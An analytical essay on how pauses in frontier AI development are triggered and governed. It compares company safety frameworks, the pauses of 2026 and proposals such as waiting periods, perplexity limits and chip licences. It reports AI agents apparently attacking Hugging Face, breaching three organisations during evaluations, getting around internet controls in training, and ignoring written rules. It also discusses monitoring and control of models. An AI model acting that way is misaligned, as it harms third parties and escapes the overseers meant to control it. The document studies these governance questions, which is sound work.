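The result also assumes that large needs don't become rare very suddenly. If they do, a simple limit may not be best. Suppose many floods need about $20 million and hardly any need $30 million. Forbidding some amounts just above $20 million might then help, because a mayor who wanted only a little extra would have to choose between a modest sum and one much larger than he wanted.

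An emergency trigger could use this idea by letting an official postpone its action for at most 48 hours. The official could use information that the drafters lacked, but an official who simply disliked the action could not delay it indefinitely. The limit would have to be shorter than the decision window.

### Starting and stopping as separate choices

A trigger can start an action by itself and let a person decide when to end it. In Texas, relays cut power automatically, but companies may not reduce the total amount cut without ERCOT's approval. Restoring power too soon could push the frequency down again. By 2.30am on 15 February, ERCOT had ordered 1,500 MW restored, but by that evening the cuts had risen to 20,000 MW.

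People often have more time and information at the end of an emergency than at the start. Suppose a town has evacuated because a dam might fail. Sensors now indicate that the dam is safe, but such readings are wrong one time in ten. Letting people return to an unsafe town would do 200 units of harm on average, while each extra day away does 5. An automatic return would therefore do 20 units of expected harm, while waiting two days for an engineer who can reliably check the dam would do 10. Waiting is better, even though the evacuation itself may have had to start at once.

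If ending an action requires a decision, the action also continues when nobody decides. The sanctions on Iran will remain in force, at least for the countries that recognise them, until the Council adopts a resolution to lift them. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution. This makes the threat of sanctions more credible, because Iran cannot wait for them to lapse, but mistaken sanctions could last for years.

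An emergency action can end automatically or when a person decides to end it. The choice should depend on whether stopping too early or continuing too long does more harm. A design can also let a person extend an action that would otherwise end automatically. People evacuated from below a dam should stay away until an engineer has inspected it, but a curfew that starts automatically should lapse after a few weeks unless the legislature votes to extend it.

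## How pauses in frontier AI are decided today

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, decide for themselves when to pause. A pause is a temporary halt to a named activity, such as training a model, releasing it or using it in AI research. Several companies have published thresholds at which they would hold a model back, and some of these are worded like triggers that act by themselves. But the main pauses of 2026 all began because managers decided to stop.

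### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get that advice from it, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. Unless it had these safeguards ready in time, the developer would probably have to pause development as its models approached this capability.

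Karnofsky hoped this would appeal to people who disagree about how near the danger is. Those who expect dangerous models soon could accept it because safeguards would also come soon. It would also suit people who doubt such models will ever arrive, because they would be agreeing to little more than some testing.

The indicator is the weak point because nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices would try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may still be unable to help anyone make a weapon. Karnofsky suggested acting when a model seems to be nearing the threshold, which would mean more false alarms but fewer misses.

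Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. Karnofsky thought voluntary promises would not be enough without outside auditors and, eventually, regulation. He also thought early versions of these policies could include an escape clause for a developer about to lose its lead to a less careful rival.

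### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says Anthropic's original policy was to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic made this pledge a little indirectly, writing that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

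Anthropic had begun to loosen the conditions by October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In Kaplow's terms, it was replacing rules with standards. It stopped specifying tests in advance, because its best tests kept changing, and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help would no longer trigger stronger safeguards, only further evaluation.

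Anthropic removed the pause pledge on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, the company said that the policy had led it to build better safeguards, including filters that block help with weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). But it had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was poor evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

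Anthropic also blamed slow government action and a political climate that favoured growth over safety, and it doubted that any company could meet the requirements for later levels on its own. RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

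Competition explains Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge better than ambiguous tests do. Anthropic had dealt with ambiguous tests by adding safeguards whenever it was unsure, much as Karnofsky recommended. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It was in much the same position as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

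Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, although the policy allows Anthropic to pause in that case.

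Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, effective computing grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

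### Who decides at each company

The table applies the do-nothing test to the published frameworks of three developers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Who assesses the risk | Staff, in a report every three to six months | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Staff, with outside experts |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
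| If nobody decides, a release | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| If nobody decides, training already under way | Continues | Continues | Continues |

All three companies require someone's approval before releasing a model that may be dangerous, whereas training continues unless someone stops it. This arrangement made sense when the main worry was what customers might do with a model, but it is less suitable if a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it.

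At Anthropic, the two officers make the final decision on both development and release. The board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors creating similar risks anyway.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to an automatic pause. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In self-improvement, for example, a model is Critical if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. But the halt starts only if someone at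 OpenAI finds that a model is Critical, and OpenAI also writes the standard that the safeguards must meet before development can resume.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company found on 7 August that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. It required closer monitoring and its strictest security, under which some training and testing continued while many other tasks stayed paused. This is a defensible reading of the rule, since the finding was preliminary and OpenAI had by then specified some safeguards, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the word "halt". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

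Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", meant to warn staff before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, staff assess it and plan a response, which may include changing the threshold if they judge that the model is still far from dangerous. Further development requires adequate security, but not the approval that a release needs. Under the firmer 2024 version quoted by Karnofsky, if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put development or release on hold, or add further protections. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's section on governance thin. The section names no person or committee, so outsiders cannot tell who gives the human confirmation.

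*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto. The grades cover the written frameworks rather than the companies' behaviour, and they predate the 2026 versions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

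Immature science cannot fully explain the vagueness. Governance had the widest gap between the median company (20%) and the best practice found at any company (75%), and a company needs no new research to name the person who can order a pause. The law may also discourage precision. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

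### The pauses of 2026

| Pause | Event | Company recognised it | Pause began |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some model use, then some training | Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Model use at once; training by early August |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | Breaches of three organisations, from April | By 23 July | 23 July |
| OpenAI: most work on its most capable models | Unauthorised internet access, 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |
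| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | None | Not applicable | Announced 30 November |

All four pauses fail the do-nothing test, because the work would have continued if managers had done nothing. They were not confirmation triggers either, because no published rule required someone to approve or refuse a pause after these events. The companies' written thresholds covered what a model can do, but three of the pauses followed something models had already done, and the fourth followed no particular event.

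#### OpenAI in July and August

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI recognised that its own agents were probably responsible. It says it immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or reach the internet. The July dates come from OpenAI's August technical report on the incident.

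OpenAI took longer to pause training. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, one type of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The wording suggests that this pause had ended by then, in which case it began by 4 August, at most 15 days after the company recognised its agents. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

A rule that stopped training as soon as OpenAI confirmed its responsibility could have saved at most those two weeks. It would have saved none of the nine days before 20 July, because OpenAI had not yet confirmed its responsibility. To act sooner, a rule would need a machine-readable indicator, such as an agent connecting to a system outside its test environment.

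OpenAI has since built something close to this. Software monitors models during training and testing, and the company aims for an alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

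This system still fails the do-nothing test, because the activity continues if nobody answers the alert. The instruction to pause when in doubt helps only if someone is awake and willing to follow it. At the London Metal Exchange, staff sent warnings about nickel to managers who were asleep. If the software stopped the activity after 30 minutes unless someone had cleared it, staff would have a half-hour veto window.

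#### OpenAI in September

OpenAI's second pause came faster. Press Trust of India reported that an agent got around internet controls during a training run on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September the company had announced a much wider pause. On this timeline, an automatic rule could have started the wider pause at most five days sooner. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, which would make the delay much longer. In November OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard.

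#### Anthropic in July and November

Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations on 23 July. A week later it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. If Anthropic stopped the evaluations because of those breaches, the pause may have come almost four months after the first one. Most of that time probably passed before anyone noticed the breaches, so a faster decision would have made little difference. American banks' reported capital similarly lags behind their actual condition.

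No trigger prompted Anthropic to move the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay. He will extend it if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January. A rule based on incidents would not have started this delay, and an automatic rule could not have shortened it. Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to improve their successors, and OpenAI's leaders proposed capability thresholds that would each require further safeguards.

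### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the agreement sets out four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team and bring in an external auditor to check that the monitoring works, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The agreement does not prescribe a common auditor or testing method.

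The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, CNA (2026) reported:

- **By 31 December 2026** they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for controls that monitor models in "critical areas".
- **By 31 January 2027** they will have minimum standards for those controls. They will also aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

Nothing in the Accord would start a pause by itself. It contains no capability threshold, and it does not require a company to stop work if an auditor finds a problem, although the board committee is supposed to make sure someone fixes it. Its deadlines depend only on the calendar, and a company that misses one faces no legal penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In early December the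 signatories had not fully defined the critical areas they will monitor, according to Semafor, as cited in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

The auditors could still be useful to a later trigger. The people who now record that a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that would have to pause. An outside auditor would have less to lose by recording it, though the company would still pay the auditor.

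### The case for leaving the decision with people

Nobody yet has an indicator of dangerous capability good enough to stop a company's work automatically. Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed its biological threshold even after commissioning a laboratory trial. Its July revision specified that the self-improvement threshold is not crossed when AI tools greatly speed up research but something else keeps overall progress level. If an automatic pause had relied on the earlier wording, whether training stopped could have depended on a question that the drafters had not settled.

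A false alarm could also do serious harm, because a long pause may lose a company its lead and delays whatever good the next model would have done. The expected-loss calculation favours human confirmation more when alarms are less reliable and when false alarms do more harm.

People can also fit a pause to the problem. In July OpenAI quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work task by task. It later gave priority to safety research when moving work to its new systems. Halting everything would have stopped some of the research OpenAI needed to resume safely. But this is mainly an argument for letting people decide how a pause ends, which they could still do if an automatic trigger stopped the work immediately.

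Anthropic's November delay shows that managers can act before any threshold is met. Amodei said the delay freed staff to work on security and helped them find and fix more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems. A self-executing trigger would still let managers do this, since a company can always pause earlier than its rules require.

Some people think that no pause is needed. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* recalls that when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt in 2023, critics replied that it would hold back innovation and help whoever carried on. Trump continues to support rapid development. To someone who expects no emergency, every automatic pause would be a false alarm, whereas a person who had to confirm the pause could at least refuse it. Karnofsky answered that such a skeptic gives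 up very little by accepting an if-then commitment, because its condition would never be met. That is true only if tests rarely flag harmless models as dangerous, and Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that tests often cannot distinguish the two.

The objection about rivals is harder to answer, because an automatic rule inside one company would stop that company whatever its competitors did. In June Anthropic called for a system for governments and developers to decide together when to slow down, but it admitted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. People deciding whether to pause can consider what rivals seem to be doing, but they can also use it as an excuse not to pause.

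The people who now decide whether to pause have a lot to lose if they do. Anthropic's chief executive has answered to public shareholders since the company went public in November. The shares were up about 8% early on the day he announced the delay, so investors did not obviously punish it, but one morning's trading is little evidence. Slow decisions may also become a bigger problem. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so a company that takes a month to decide may now build much more in that month than it would have a year earlier.

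Four pauses in five months show that managers will sometimes stop. That count leaves out the times managers considered a pause and decided against it, because a company has no reason to announce those. Researchers have been able to estimate bail judges' hidden mistakes, but the same method would not work here because there are too few frontier developers and each faces different events.

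## Proposals for AI pauses that start without a further decision

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted the rule that comes closest to a self-executing AI pause now in use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable".

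Most other proposals for automatic pauses are still on paper.

| Proposal | Indicator | Action | If nobody decides anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | A new model advances the frontier | The model stays out of research on more capable models | The wait starts and ends by itself |
| Perplexity limit | How well a model predicts text | Development stops at an agreed score | Not settled |
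| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a test for dangerous abilities | Its developer and rivals pause related work | Work continues |
| Compute pause button | None; an official gives an order | Data centres stop large AI jobs | Work continues |
| Expiring chip licence | Time since the last renewal | Chips stop or slow down | Chips stop |
| Breakout limit | Time a country would need to build a dangerous model | Factories stop making AI chips | Depends on who makes the estimate |

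### The 14-day wait

AI companies have used their models for years to do small jobs, such as writing code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model might one day build its successor with no human involved, and the successor might do the same. Amodei thinks no company should allow this. He proposes a rule between these extremes, under which a new model may eventually help build the next one, but only after people have had time to study it. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, he argues that even a 14-day wait prevents the fastest version of this loop, in which each model starts improving the next one immediately.

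Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend it substantially. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between his recommendation and his own company's rule to pressure from investors and competitors.

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March and records that it advances the frontier. Until 15 March, researchers may look for flaws in the model but may not use it to help design its successor. The wait applies even if every manager is away for those two weeks, so the rule passes the do-nothing test. The wait also ends without anyone's approval, because the release condition is a date. Unless someone extends the wait, researchers may use the model to help design its successor from 15 March, whatever they have learned about it.

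The weak point is an earlier step, in which someone at Anthropic judges whether the model "advances the frontier". That person knows that a yes will keep the company's best model out of its most valuable work for two weeks. "Advances the frontier" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and under the stricter form of the do-nothing test the person judging it is close to being a confirmer. Anthropic could fix most of this weakness by reversing the default, so that every new model waits unless an outside evaluator finds it no more capable than the last one. It would also have to decide whether the rule covers a half-trained version, since the 14 days begin when training ends.

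Safety, security and alignment research is exempt from the wait. The exemption makes sense, because people cannot study a model without using it, but it requires a second judgment about which projects qualify. A better way of spotting a model's mistakes, for example, can also help train a stronger model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, objects that the company makes this judgment itself. Amodei wrote that an evaluator could judge whether a project qualifies, but he did not promise that anyone outside the company would check the 14-day wait or that Anthropic would publish a log.

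The same commentator runs coding agents under a file of written rules, and one agent twice ignored a rule in capital letters. He concludes that agents can ignore written rules but not a block in the software. Anthropic could apply this to itself by having its computers reject research jobs that use the new model before day 15. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to remove the block, which would leave a record for the evaluators who already work inside the company.

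### How much time a wait buys

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone that outcome by 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, and he thinks the company should stop, whatever its rivals do.

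His calculation is generous to Anthropic in one respect because, as he points out, it assumes that nothing else happens during a wait, but researchers go on working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays progress by only 10 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay is 30 days.

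Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the rule to a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how quickly AI could advance. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.

| Wait for each new model | Delay to superintelligence in the forecasting model | Delay if research stopped during six waits |
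|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 126 days | 360 days |

The last column extends Häggström's calculation to the longer wait. The difference between the columns only roughly indicates the effect of continuing with older models, because the forecasting model may not have six generations. Any such forecast also depends heavily on how much it assumes AI will speed up research. But both estimates fall short of Amodei's own aim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on making models safer.

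A short wait could still be worthwhile if 14 days were enough to find a serious flaw in a new model. Adding up the days of delay would not measure that benefit. Anthropic's experience with biology tests is discouraging, because better models appeared before a long laboratory trial finished.

### A law and its regulator

Some critics think even the 90-day version is much too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A permanent ban needs no trigger, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covered.

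According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the regulators who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects large companies with plenty of lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. The commentator at Tech Trenches similarly argues that a newcomer would face the same tests, evaluators and waits as Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion on the stock market, but with far less money.

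Le Pogam's fear applies less to the proposed law's fixed 60-day wait than to the power to lengthen it "substantially" or block a model altogether. A regulator has little room to abuse the fixed wait, because it applies to every new frontier model and ends on a known date. The government could much more easily use the power to extend or block against a company that has annoyed it. Congress could limit that power, for example by letting the agency add up to 60 days and requiring a vote for anything longer.

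Anthropic had earlier been promoting a very different draft bill in Congress, which became public in October. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be halted under the bill, and only a federal judge in Washington could order it. The danger had to be imminent and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. This trigger therefore needs confirmation from both the department and a judge. It protects companies well against an unjustified halt, but a judge who has to be convinced of imminent danger will probably act late, if at all. The waiting period requires no such proof because it starts before anyone has found a danger.

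### Limits measured by perplexity

On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a series of capability thresholds, each of which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. According to Reece, Amodei cares mainly about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders care mainly about how far it advances. OpenAI's leaders had earlier considered speed too, and suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world might agree to limit how much the capability of frontier AI grows each year.

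A threshold needs an indicator. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens in the test, then:

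**Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens**

Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and right would score zero. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the scores of several of the company's models on its own code. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability that the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What the model could do |
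|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully in steps |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown; Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. But he names no limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The plan so far has an indicator and a rough release condition, but not yet a threshold or a body to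 check the indicator and the condition.

Perplexity has an advantage over a test of dangerous abilities because a computer can calculate it during training, before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Once developers had agreed on a perplexity limit, software could automatically stop any training run that reached it. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus also prefers a perplexity limit to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

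However, a model can become much more capable while its perplexity score hardly changes. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, and Pachocki admits that it misses later gains such as step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all the progress of those years. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. This brings back the judgment that a single number was meant to avoid, and OpenAI's leaders accept that people will need "some degree of judgment" to interpret the standards.

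Choosing the threshold is hard too. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess, like the half-point threshold in the Sahm rule. The lowest score that a perfect model could reach is also unknown, since some text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects smaller improvements near that floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so if the limits were equally spaced, each lower one would allow a larger gain than the one before.

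#### Comparing scores between companies

Companies train on different data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total surprise of 1 on the word "function". The model that treats the word as one token averages 1 per token, while the one that splits it into two averages 0.5. Dividing by the number of letters instead would solve this problem, but not the differences in data. Microsoft's AI chief says that companies' scores are not directly comparable, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no published figures from other developers.

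An outside body could test every model on the same secret text. Companies that cheat on tests usually try to make their models look better, for instance by training on the questions. If low perplexity triggered a pause, a company trying to avoid the pause would want its model to look worse, which is much easier. It could leave one kind of text out of pretraining, pass the test and add that text later. The outside body would therefore have to repeat the test after each stage of training.

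### Pausing together after a failed test

A company that pauses alone may just lose its lead to a competitor. To address this, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. The developers would study the problem, add safeguards and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

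Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, developers take part voluntarily, under public pressure. In the other three, they sign an agreement, share an auditor who tests all their models, or have a legal duty to test and pause. Even with a legal duty, training goes on until managers stop it, so the scheme fails the do-nothing test, as does the border closure that needs a minister's order.

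Coordinated pausing also means that one developer's false alarm stops the others. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and 5% of tests wrongly flag a harmless model. The industry would then average one false alarm a year. A developer that paused only for its own models would stop about once every five years, whereas under coordinated pausing it would stop about once a year. Developers might tolerate this because they all stop together and none loses ground to another, as in an American trading halt, but they could still lose ground to companies that don't take part.

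#### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to hold back new products could be seen as one. Good intentions may not make such a promise legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as one of the main obstacles to their scheme.

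In September, Amodei described some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, he asked the US government to consider exemptions that would let AI companies set safety standards together. The 14-day wait carries less legal risk because a company that makes a rule only for itself has not agreed to anything with its rivals. A statute that imposed the same wait on every company would not depend on an agreement either. Of the three, a private pact that takes effect whenever one member's model fails a test therefore faces the most legal difficulty.

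### Pauses built into chips

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to keep track of than ideas. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis, 2025) sets out technical measures for a coordinated halt. Governments could put such measures in place before deciding whether to use them. This kind of pause is not automatic, because someone still has to decide to start it, but the preparation shortens the time between the decision and its effect, just as preparing the tax authority's computers speeds up a stimulus payment.

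In 2024, the researcher James Petrie published a design in which an AI chip works only while it holds an up-to-date licence from a regulator. If the regulator does nothing, the licences expire and the chips stop. Petrie thought that manufacturers could add this to some existing chips with a software update, although people with physical access and the right equipment could defeat it.

Whether the chips can stop safely depends on what they are doing. A training run can save its progress and resume later, but the same kinds of chip also answer customers' questions, and some of those customers may by now be hospitals or power companies. An expired licence could instead slow the connections between chips, which large training runs need, while smaller jobs continue. Even so, whoever controlled the licences could shut down much of a country's computing, and so could a hacker who stole the keys.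 Le Pogam's objection is stronger here than against a 60-day wait. The opposite danger is that officials renew every licence out of habit, as has happened with America's emergency over Iran.

In arms control, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to make enough material for one nuclear weapon. A similar measure could govern a pause in AI. If training a dangerous model takes 12 million chip-months, a country with 2 million chips could build it in six months. That leaves just enough time if inspectors need two months to notice and other countries need four to respond.

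Breakout time shrinks as training methods improve. If the methods became three times as efficient in a year, the same model would take only 4 million chip-months, and 2 million chips would finish it in two months. Governments could require factories to stop making AI chips automatically once the estimated breakout time fell below six months. But the country would already have its 2 million chips, and it would have to give up two-thirds of them to restore the original breakout time. A production halt would also have to begin well before the danger, because a new chip takes months to make. Someone would have to estimate breakout time from secret training methods and uncertain chip counts, so the automatic halt would still depend on considerable human judgment.

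### Whether companies respond too slowly

In an incident, the time to decide can run out before a company knows there is a decision to make, as happened to OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face. Speed is therefore a strong argument for a trigger that stops agents when software detects them connecting to a forbidden system, but a weak argument for one that waits for a company to confirm what happened.

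Recursive self-improvement is slower, at least for now. METR found a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, and attributed around 80% of it to the company's own use of AI. In September, Amodei thought a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. Companies took about two weeks at most to pause training after they recognised a problem in July, which is much shorter than 6 to 12 months.

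The waiting period helps because managers would otherwise have to refuse their own researchers a better tool each time a new model arrived, while a competitor might be using its own new model. With the wait already in force, the awkward decision is to make an exception. Speed is not a good argument for the rule, because managers know weeks ahead when a training run will end and could schedule the decision for that day.

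### Whether rivals would believe it

A pause has to reassure a competitor, which is harder than frightening an opponent with a nuclear threat. In the earlier example, a 9% chance of retaliation was enough to frighten the opponent. The following invented payoffs are for one of two developers.

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 5 | −10 |
| It races | 3 | 0 |

If the developer thinks the other will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 5q − 10(1 − q) and racing is worth 3q. Both developers would rather pause together than race, but pausing is the better choice for each only if q is above 10/12, or about 83%. If racing carried a fine worth more than 10, pausing would be better whatever the other did.

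Nobody can be that sure now. Tech Trenches points out that people outside Anthropic saw neither the original date for its next training run nor the new one. OpenAI's leaders complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. In February Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause, and competitors will remember that. Evaluators inside each company would help if they could report that a wait had taken place. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks and considers them essential for verifying any pacing promise.

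A one-sided commitment can backfire. If a company proves that it will stop for 60 days after every new model, its rivals know when they can overtake it. A company can protect itself by pausing only if the others do, but then a single refusal keeps the scheme from starting, like the second-country condition in the pandemic bonds. The commentator at Tech Trenches said an earlier Anthropic pledge would never have to be kept because one rival would always hold out.

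### The lost lead

A trading halt stops everyone at once, and 15 minutes later they continue where they left off. An AI pause works this way only among those who pause. A company or country may find it easy to lift its own pause, but it cannot undo what others did in the meantime. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks while Anthropic was holding back its next training run.

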